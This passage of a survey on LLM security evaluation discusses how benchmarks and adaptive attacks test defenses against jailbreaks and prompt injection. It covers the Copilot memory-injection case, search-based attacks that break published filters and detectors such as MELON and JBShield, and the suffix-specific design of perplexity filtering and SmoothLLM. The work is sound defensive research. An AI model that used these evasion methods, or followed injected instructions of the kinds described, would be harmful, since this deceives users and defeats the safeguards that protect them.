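An empty cell means that none of the six audited benchmarks tests that kind of attack, but other benchmarks might. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two benchmarks for excessive output, both released before the audit. Iyer and colleagues cite one of them, BenchOverflow, as a source of attacks but did not include it among the benchmarks they mapped.

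Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) built the benchmark *BenchOverflow* from requests that invite very long answers without asking for anything forbidden. They tested nine strategies on nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and capped each answer at 5,000 tokens. Every model gave longer answers to these requests than to everyday ones, and some strategies often produced answers that reached the cap.

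They also tested a simple defense, a fixed reminder to be concise. It shortened the answers but did not stop the strongest strategies, and for most of the nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, it reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reply to everyday questions shrank from 647 tokens to 51, and the share of fully adequate replies fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. GPT-5's replies shrank by about 30% with no loss of quality. Without a benchmark that measured both length and quality, the reminder might have looked like an easy fix for every model.

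Researchers have also built more specialized defenses for this supposedly untested area. Zhang and colleagues describe RecurrentDetector, which monitors a model's internal activity for signs of an endless loop and stops the output. It detected loops with 95.24% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 2.59%, though it needs access to the model's internals. Another system, PD³F, changes the order in which a server handles requests and pushes the model to finish suspiciously long answers. It identified more than 99% of attacks of three kinds, but it can misclassify a legitimate request for a long program as an attack.

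Defenses have therefore appeared without a standard test, but its absence has made them hard to compare, since each team chooses its own metrics and assumptions about the attacker. Jailbreak research had a similar problem before HarmBench. Zhang and colleagues also say that most work on overlong reasoning aims to save money in normal use, and that few methods are designed to withstand an attacker who deliberately raises costs.

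### Combinations of properties

Iyer and colleagues give AgentDojo the maximum score for indirect injection. *The Devil is in the Context*, published in November 2026, examines that kind of attack far more closely. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, classifies each prompt injection by nine properties, which cover the planted text, the user's task and the system. It includes a property only if changing it affects which defenses could work. Each property has two forms, and the second usually takes more effort to construct or depends on an extra feature of the system.

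| Property | Simpler form | More elaborate form |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | Untrusted | Trusted by the system |
| Number of planted texts | One | Several that work together |
| Visibility to the user | Visible | Hidden |
| Readability for a person | Plain | Needs decoding or translation |
| Trigger | None | Acts only under a stated condition |
| Lasting change to the agent | No | Yes, for example in its memory |
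| Relation to the user's task | Off topic | On topic |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
| User's original task | Disrupted | Completed as requested |

The researchers applied this scheme to nine benchmarks and found that most of them concentrate on simple attacks, which use one visible, readable instruction with no trigger and no lasting effect. A benchmark's size was a poor indicator of how varied its attacks were. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains 208,095 different attacks collected in a public competition, but they all belong to four scenarios involving an email assistant.

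Taken together, the nine benchmarks cover the individual properties fairly well, because specialized benchmarks supply the rarer ones. They do less well on combinations. Suppose that one benchmark hides its instructions and another splits them across several documents. A defense could pass both and still fail against instructions that are hidden and split, since neither benchmark contains such a case. To measure this, the researchers took the properties two at a time. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations:

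$$\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2 = 144$$

The benchmarks left 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2%) untested. Of the 36 combinations of two elaborate forms, 15 (41.7%) were untested. The other four gaps were among the remaining 108 combinations.

A documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why combinations of attack techniques matter. An ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein contained planted instructions. Copilot summarized the document as requested and asked whether the summary had helped. The user's reply triggered Copilot to save a malicious instruction in its memory, where it influenced later conversations. A defense that restricts what untrusted documents can do might block an immediate harmful action, but Copilot could later treat the saved instruction as trusted guidance. A test that lacked either memory or a trigger would not reveal this problem.

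Some of the gaps may come from how the researchers counted. AgentDojo does not specify which sources its agent trusts, so they had to leave that property blank. They also classified LLMail-Inject by scenario, which may hide variety among the contestants' attacks. Some gaps are also easier to fill than others. Anyone can encode an existing instruction, but testing memory requires an agent with memory. On the other hand, pairs are a lenient standard, because the Copilot attack combined at least three elaborate forms.

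The researchers then tested whether new combinations expose weaknesses. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office setting and had a language model rewrite each one so that the attack was conditional, on topic and aimed only at changing content. They ran the original and rewritten versions on GPT-5.6-Luna, first with no added defense and then with each of four defenses. Every original attack failed. The table shows the results for the rewritten attacks.

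| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text | 7.5% | 90% |
| No added defense | 17.5% | Not listed here |
| MELON, which compares behavior with and without the user's task | 20% | Not listed here |

All of these setups would have appeared equally secure on the original cases. But with only 40 cases, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, so MELON did worse than no defense by a single attack. The researchers had also chosen GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted all 40 originals, so its score could only stay the same or get worse. They changed three properties at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. It does show that a perfect score on familiar cases can hide failures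 on close variants.

### Giving a detector the taxonomy

If a benchmark's list of attacks can mislead the people who build defenses, a fuller taxonomy might help them. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this idea on jailbreaks. They argue that many filters look for categories of harm, which may not become apparent until late in a multi-turn attack. A detector designed to recognize the attackers' techniques might flag the earlier steps.

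*Guarding the Guardrails* draws on attacks by 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each spent two hours trying to break Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks included eliciting biased or harmful statements and extracting a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then labeled each conversation using a taxonomy that had seven families and, in the paper's 2025 version, 50 techniques.

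Role-play and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of those. Of the seven families, data poisoning, which includes gradual escalation, had the highest success rate, at 17.2%, and encoding had the lowest, at 9.4%. Requests with no technique worked 6.4% of the time. These rates are weak grounds for ranking the families because most conversations mixed several techniques and some tasks were much easier than others.

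For the detection test, the researchers selected 91 successful attacks and showed GPT-5 the user's side of each conversation. GPT-5 had to name the jailbreak technique or answer that the conversation was benign. It caught 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78% with it in its instructions. Thirteen attacks went from missed to caught, and two went from caught to missed.

All 91 conversations were attacks, however, so the test could not measure false alarms. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognize attacks, or it may only have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. A second experiment gives some reason to suspect that it only made GPT-5 quicker to apply the label. When GPT-5 had to identify the techniques in each conversation, the average share of correct families it found rose only from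 0.22 to 0.26.

Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same student challenge. The taxonomy they supplied was therefore shaped partly by the conversations they used to test the detector, and the gain might be smaller against a family of attacks that the students never tried.

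## The view that only attacks adapted to a defense can test it

Researchers publish a benchmark's list of attacks, developers build a defense knowing what is on the list, and a real attacker then studies the defense and decides what to try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this order makes static tests misleading. On this view, no fixed list can show that a defense is secure, however many attack families it covers.

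Their standard comes from computer security, where a system counts as secure only if the strongest attackers, knowing its design, cannot reliably break it. A score averaged over known attacks doesn't measure this. A filter that stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a list scores 99%, even if someone who studies the filter can write a working variant in an afternoon.

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, applied this standard to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. Attacks adapted to the defenses raised the ASR above 90% for most of them.

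### How an adaptive test works

A static test replays existing attacks, often written against older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker starts from the finished defense and looks for an input that gets past it. Many papers use a test in between, running a general attack program such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this inadequate too, because the program targets only the model and not the defense around it.

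Their own attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each came to working, and uses the most promising to propose the next batch. Their four kinds of search differ mainly in how they produce new candidates.

The researchers tried gradient search, using GCG, on only one defense, and they describe current gradient methods as unreliable. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model makes five attempts per session and sees the results, and training updates its weights toward whatever scored well. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks. One language model rewrites them and another rates them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case. For the last kind of search, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

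### Twelve defenses retested

Three of the defenses work through prompts. Spotlighting marks text to distinguish trusted from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defenses, but evolutionary search raised the rate above 95% for both. RPO adds an optimized prompt to protect against jailbreaks. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning defeated it in 98% of cases and gradient search in 96%.

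Three other defenses rely on training. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, but evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ, another defense against prompt injection, and reached 100% on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, which disrupts harmful internal representations.

Four filters did little better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

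The last two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the incoming text. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the adapted attack redirected the model about as well as it would have with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. A search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

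The researchers ran eight of the setups on the same AgentDojo cases with several models. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models, along with the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
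| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack even without a defense, so a developer who tested a useless defense on it with those attacks would have recorded a perfect score. On Gemini, however, Spotlighting lowered the ASR of the static attack by only two points, which was enough to show that the defense did almost nothing.

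The search program succeeded in 69% of 29 combinations of task, model and defense, while at least one person succeeded in each of them. The comparison favors people because the program had one run at each case, while many contestants could try it. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Static tests have lost even more of their value since 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a later public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red teaming is close to saturation. But people found these attacks while attacking other models, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what the same people could do with a fresh attempt.

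### A missing family or a shallow search

A benchmark can miss a weakness because it lacks the relevant family of attacks, which is the problem Iyer and colleagues looked for in their audit of six benchmarks. It can also miss one because it includes only a few weak or outdated examples from the right family. Adding families solves only the first problem, while the second requires searching harder for attacks within a family the benchmark already includes.

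Several of the successful attacks used familiar methods. One that beat RPO presented the request as part of a work of fiction. The attacks on the trained defenses mostly impersonated system messages, and one that beat Prompt Sandwiching made the attacker's task look like a necessary step in the user's task. The evolutionary search also tried encodings, other languages and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues say that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy.

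If that is right, a coverage map would not have predicted these failures. Such a map already gives HarmBench full credit for persuasion, and its cells don't show how strong the attacks are.

The evidence is limited because nobody sorted the successful attacks systematically, and because the automated attackers were themselves language models, which may lean toward tricks that people have already written about. The static figures in the table also come from a single AgentDojo template, so the experiment compares search with a very short list of attacks. A longer, more varied list might have exposed some of the same weaknesses.

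Whether an attack counts as new also depends on how fine the taxonomy is. The attack that beat MELON gave instructions that applied only under a certain condition. A broad taxonomy would class it simply as prompt injection, but *The Devil is in the Context* treats a trigger as a separate property. A benchmark built on that finer taxonomy would have had a reason to include such an attack.

Training on strong attacks can also leave gaps if the attacks lack variety. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on injections from a strong reinforcement-learning attacker, most of which followed one of two templates. The average success rate of static attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one unseen family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An evolutionary search still succeeded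 40% of the time, down from 57.5%.

### JBShield and the family it was built for

A 2026 retest of the jailbreak defense JBShield gives a clearer example of shallow search. JBShield measures two signals in a model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers calibrated the jailbreak signal separately for each attack family. They reported an attack success rate of 0% even against versions of GCG modified to weaken the defense.

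*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports new attacks on JBShield using Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield still caught nearly all the prompts. Derya and Sunar then made the attack also suppress the harmful-content signal. In the strongest of their main settings, it succeeded 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector and 30.7% against its mitigation component, which steers the model's internal activity back toward refusal. Recalibrating JBShield with a different number of examples did not help, and in one case the attack reached 38% against mitigation.

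Those rates exclude prompts for which the attack produced no candidate. Across all 100 HarmBench prompts in the main setting, the attack's success rates were lower but still substantial, at about 47% against the detector and about 27% against mitigation.

The attack belongs to the GCG family, and JBShield had been calibrated on GCG examples. JBShield detected 98% of ordinary GCG prompts and almost none of the adapted ones. A benchmark could have listed GCG, tested only ordinary GCG prompts and reported excellent protection.

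JBShield's developers had tried an adaptive attack, so the word "adaptive" in a paper does not guarantee a strong test. Derya and Sunar could not establish what went wrong, because the original paper does not describe its attack in detail and they found no public code. In image research, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the developers of those defenses had also attempted adaptive tests. Developers have little incentive to break their own work, and may stop at the first attack that fails.

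The same caution applies to Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement, which compares a prompt's internal activity at several layers with that of ordinary prompts. Their best adapted attack succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. However, the new defense caught only 58% of unmodified prompts from PAIR, which writes fluent text, while JBShield caught 77%. The new defense needs no jailbreak examples for calibration, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who tested it only with adapted versions of GCG would have missed this weakness, so testing one family of attacks thoroughly does not remove the need to test others.

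### How much effort to allow the attacker

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Schwinn and colleagues object that an attacker without constraints is more useful as a sanity check than as a model of a realistic threat. They want the definition of the threat to include the resources an attacker must spend. A bank's safe, for instance, is secure enough if opening it would cost a thief more than the contents are worth.

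Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense is not secure in any strong sense if it can be broken with a day of computing on rented processors. Their results also suggest that the assumption mattered less than it might seem. For the setups in the table, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding cases where the search failed.

Attackers' access may matter more than their computing power. The search against filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which real attackers often can't see. Someone who hides instructions on a webpage usually can't watch a stranger's agent read them. They can rehearse on their own account if the product is public, but the developer may notice the failed attempts. A test with unrestricted feedback measures what a well-placed attacker could do, and probably overstates the danger from most others.

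The November 2026 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues show how much the result depends on the attacker. They had 16 cooperating AI agents search for injections in 100 simulated tasks, with a limit of 320 queries per task. When the attackers were older Gemini models with 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every task. When the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of tasks with 150 queries and 66% with 320.

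A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the attacker and the budget, and it may no longer hold when a better attacker model comes out. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the weakest Gemini attacker in 79% of tasks and the strongest in 31%.

These figures do not measure how often Gemini fails in real use. Google had switched off the safeguards outside the model, and the attacker's goals were random harmless actions, so the model could not block the attacks by detecting harm. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, a weaker attacker model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 queries.

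### Filters and casual attackers

A defense that an expert can beat may still stop most attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call limited but useful, because filters block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. They also found that combining several filters did not stop their adapted attacks.

Their competition offers some evidence about ordinary attackers, since beginners entered alongside experts and none of them knew which defenses were running. On one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON made less difference on other models and none on one setting of GPT-5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, although differences between the contestants who tried each version could explain the increase.

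Filters also reduce the share of ordinary tasks a model completes, as the table's last column shows. Gemini completed 74% of these tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best. An operator worried mainly about casual misuse might reasonably choose a weaker filter that interferes less.

Some defenses outside the 12 have held up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study, an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Checking for secrets is easier than general safety filtering, presumably because the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for.

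Nasr and colleagues also left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted material. Injected text cannot change a plan that already exists, so most of their attacks would have failed automatically. The drawback of these defenses is that many tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing these defenses and describes their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as still unknown.

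### Why these tests are hard to compare and repeat

Adaptive tests lack much of the comparability that HarmBench was meant to provide. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and kinds of search for different defenses, and they warn that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable. Their method can show that a defense is broken, but it can't reliably rank the 12 defenses or prove that any of them is safe.

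Results also vary between research teams. A retest by He and colleagues covered seven of the 12 defenses, all against prompt injection, and used smaller models. On one model, the highest ASR for each defense averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, as Nasr and colleagues had also found, but the gap was much smaller, even though the retest ran them on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Against Meta SecAlign, the highest ASR was 50%, compared with 96% in the earlier tests. The difference could come from the models, the cases or the skill of the attackers.

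Repeating an old test on a new model is often impossible. Kurakin and colleagues say that most researchers withhold the code for their adaptive attacks or the attacker models because they fear misuse. One response is to standardize the attacker's opportunities instead of the attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to ten rounds against each defense and starts the search afresh every time.

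Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why such problems are worse for language models than they were for image classifiers. Like Schwinn and colleagues, they note that a jailbreaker may type anything, since a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt, and that automated attacks were weak in early 2025. The weak attacks also hurt defenders, who could not generate strong ones automatically while building a defense and trained on known attacks instead.

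The systems have also become harder to study. Companies update hosted models without announcing it and add safeguards whose details they keep private. Rando and colleagues agree that these safeguards protect users, but say they also prevent outsiders from running rigorous adaptive tests. Automated judges add another source of error, because an attacker program may learn to fool them. In the StruQ experiment, the attacker program earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

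Rando and colleagues subtitled the 2026 version of their paper "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They acknowledge that newer models are harder to attack on average, but say there has been little improvement against the worst attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' later results count against the second claim. With the same attacker and the full budget, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attack in 1% of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10% and Gemini 4 Argon in 66%. However, the attackers started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, which may have made the newest one look somewhat stronger than it is.

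Much like Schwinn and colleagues, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, formally defined problems for scientific work. They see attacks on real products as a separate kind of research, worth doing when the possible harm is clear even if nobody can measure it precisely.

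## Do attack lists steer which defenses get built?

The retests by Nasr and colleagues showed that static attacks can make weak defenses look strong, but not why researchers had built those defenses. Some critics blame the benchmarks, arguing that researchers build defenses against suffixes, for example, because the benchmarks list suffixes. To support that claim, critics need to show how a list could influence what people build and rule out other reasons for building the same defenses.

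### Four routes from a list to a defense

Attack lists shape defenses most directly when developers train a model on the listed attacks, as the HarmBench team did with R2D2. This is possible only if developers have enough compute to generate those attacks. In 2023, producing one GCG suffix could take hours on several graphics processors. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* therefore used human-written attacks for training instead, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

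A list can also influence how a defense is tuned, because researchers choose thresholds and other settings by checking what works on the attacks they have. The same team found that a filter reading ten tokens at a time worked best, on average, against GCG suffixes of three lengths. A different setting might have worked better against another family of attacks.

Published scores affect which finished defenses get noticed. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. Readers who see only this number are unlikely to notice that a defense works on one family of attacks and fails on another.

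Finally, some attacks take much less work to test because their code is already available. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 34 attacks, and public code exists for 25 of the 29 single-turn attacks but only three of the five multi-turn ones. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but a researcher with a week to test a defense will probably start with the attacks that already have working code.

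### How an average can reward a narrow defense

Suppose that a test suite contains four suffix attacks and one role-play attack, and that each succeeds 60% of the time against an undefended model. A new defense cuts the suffix attacks to 5% and does nothing about role-play. The average ASR becomes:

$$\frac{4\times 5\%+60\%}{5}=16\%$$

An attacker who uses role-play still succeeds 60% of the time. The table compares this defense with two other imaginary ones.

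| Defense | Average of the five attacks | Average of the two families | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cuts suffix attacks to 5% | 16% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Cuts role-play to 5% | 49% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Cuts every attack to 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The suffix defense ranks above the one that cuts every attack's success rate to 20%, because the average success rate across the five attacks is lower. But an attacker who picks the most effective attack would succeed far more often against the suffix defense. Stopping suffix attacks lowers the average by 44 points and stopping role-play lowers it by 11, a difference that exists only because the suite has more suffix attacks. Averaging within each attack family first would remove this advantage, but researchers would have to agree on what the families are.

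Seven of HarmBench's 16 methods for text are token-level searches: GCG, two of its variants and four other algorithms. Another is a plain request with no attack. None of the 16 is a multi-turn conversation, partly because of the benchmark's age, since four of the five multi-turn attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues date from 2024 or later.

Mazeika and colleagues rank models by average attack success rate, so a defense that stopped only token-level searches could improve a model's ranking considerably. The gain would be smaller if some of those searches rarely worked anyway. In the original ranking of open models, R2D2 came third though trained against GCG, behind two Llama 2 models with ordinary safety training. Mazeika and colleagues also published the spread of results behind each average and warned that training on a limited set of attacks might not generalize.

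### Defenses that depend on a peculiarity of suffixes

Perplexity filtering depends on suffixes being gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text looks to a language model. In the version tested in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, a prompt passes if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1})<T$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1})$ is the probability the model gives token $x_i$ based on the tokens before it. The left side is large when the model gives the text a low probability. The researchers set the threshold $T$ at the highest value for any plain request in AdvBench, so the filter lets all of those harmful requests through. It blocks only improbable text, so the model itself has to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary language.

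On five small models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed this filter, and none passed a version that checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens. The filters also blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary requests. GCG was the only optimized attack tested, although the researchers tried to adapt it by rewarding less surprising suffixes. In most of those trials, the suffixes stopped working before they could reliably pass the windowed filter. Kim and colleagues later produced working suffixes that looked less surprising than natural prompts.

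Attacks in readable prose don't need such adaptation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google tested a perplexity filter on prompt injections hidden in emails. The filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that even among suffix attacks, a perplexity filter stopped GCG but missed more natural-looking suffixes. A filter that judged the model's answers blocked 52% to 56% of them for each of the three suffix methods tested.

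The SmoothLLM defense depends on adversarial suffixes being fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defense makes several copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and collects the model's responses. It then checks whether most of the responses contain forbidden content and returns one that matches the majority.

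Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With $N$ copies, the chance that the defense holds is:

$$\Pr(\text{defense holds})=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, voting over ten copies raises the chance of stopping the attack from 80% to more than 99%. But if $\alpha$ is 0.3, as it might be for a readable prompt that still makes sense with a few typos, voting lowers the chance from 30% to 15%. The vote strengthens whichever outcome was already more likely. Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM therefore assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of characters in its suffix have changed.

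In experiments by Robey and colleagues, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM lowered both figures to below 1%. It was less consistent against PAIR's readable prompts, whose success rate fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4 and by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. Robey and colleagues say they designed SmoothLLM for suffix attacks, but it also gave some protection against another family of attacks.

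They suggested paraphrasing prompts instead of changing characters, and others soon tried something similar. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines the vote with rewrites that preserve a prompt's meaning. It tests this defense on three kinds of jailbreak.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defense that depends on suffixes being removable. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on what remains at each step, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If an attacker adds 20 tokens and the defense deletes up to 20, one of the versions it checks will be the original request. The defense will therefore catch the attack whenever the filter recognizes that request as harmful, whatever the suffix contains.

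Other variants of the defense handle tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt. The drawbacks are slow running times and more false alarms, because every extra version of the prompt checked is another chance to misjudge a harmless one. The guarantee also fails if the attacker rewrites the request, since deleting words from a role-play story may never recover the plain question.

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 attacks and 12 defenses and concluded that defenses often target one type of prompt, such as those with suffixes. It then compared two defenses aimed at suffixes with one that analyzes the user's goal. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The GCG figures come from Llama 2 alone, while the others are averages over eight models.

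| Defense | GCG | Readable templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51% |
| Correcting spelling | 3.6% | 45% |
| Deleting random parts of the prompt | 25% | 40% |
| Analyzing the user's intent | 39.3% | 14% |

Lu and colleagues call the two suffix defenses nearly ineffective against readable attacks. That is fair for most of the models, but correcting spelling cut the templates' success rate on GPT-4 from 50.7% to 21.4%. The intent-based defense had the opposite weakness, which a benchmark made up mostly of readable templates would have hidden.

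### JailbreakRadar's broader comparison

In *JailbreakRadar* (2025), Chu, Liu and colleagues collected 17 attacks and tested them on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. They then added eight defenses, first separately and then all together, and reported results for 16 of the attacks. The table shows average success rates for six of those attacks. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts from human-written templates, AIM is a popular role-play template, and DrAttack disguises a request with harmless-looking synonyms. The researchers tested GCG and AutoDAN only on the five open models small enough for them to run themselves.

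| Attack | No added defense | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check | PromptGuard | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 46% | 12% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | 62% | 62% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 33% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 35% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 58% | 57% | 36% |

The perplexity filter worked as its design suggests, stopping most GCG prompts and none of the readable ones. Erase-and-check was designed to guarantee protection against added tokens, yet it barely reduced the success of GCG, which adds tokens, and almost eliminated that of AutoDAN and AIM.

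One possible reason is that its safety filter did not flag many of the plain questions as forbidden. The models answered 42% of the questions without any attack, and the list includes political activities and other topics that a filter might classify as harmless. Removing a suffix doesn't help if the filter then passes the question that remains. A long jailbreak template, however, may itself trigger the filter. Whatever the reason, a defense designed for one family of attacks can work better against another.

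These results also show how the mix of attacks could reverse the ranking of two unchanged defenses. In a suite with four attacks that behave like GCG and one that behaves like AutoDAN, the average ASR would be 21% with the perplexity filter and 37% with erase-and-check. With four attacks like AutoDAN and one like GCG, it would be 58% with the perplexity filter and 10% with erase-and-check.

Even when attacks are sorted into categories, an average can still hide which ones a defense stops. Chu and colleagues put GCG, PAIR and TAP in one category because all three use feedback to improve their prompts. An average for that category would combine GCG, which the perplexity filter usually stops, with PAIR and TAP, which it does not affect.

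### How much of the literature concerns GCG

Of the 932 papers on attacks that Iyer and colleagues collected, 376 (40%) mention GCG and 259 (28%) mention AutoDAN. These mentions are weak evidence about defenses, because the collection includes papers that introduce new attacks and may cite GCG only for comparison.

We lack a count of the attacks that each defense paper tests. The survey by Xu and colleagues classifies 20 defenses by where they act and what access and resources they need, but not by the attacks their developers used to test them. Only three of the 20 (perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check) clearly depend on a peculiarity of suffixes. The largest group, with seven methods, fine-tunes the model. Suffix defenses, though well known, are therefore probably not typical. Developers could still have tested a more general defense mainly on suffixes.

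Some recent work still focuses on a single attack by choice. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how GCG works inside a model. They found that its suffixes dominate the model's internal processing just before it begins to answer, leaving the harmful request with almost no influence. Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections involved cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three small models, with little loss of general ability.

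Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test this defense on other families of attack. Hand-written jailbreaks dominated the model's processing much less than GCG suffixes did, which gives some reason to doubt that the defense would stop them. But the researchers were mainly trying to explain GCG, and presented the defense as a practical use of what they learned. They say they chose suffix attacks because these are common in automated red teaming and because their uniform structure makes them easier to study. The first reason is consistent with the claim that attack lists steer which defenses get built, but the second would apply even if no benchmark included GCG.

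### Other reasons for the focus on suffixes

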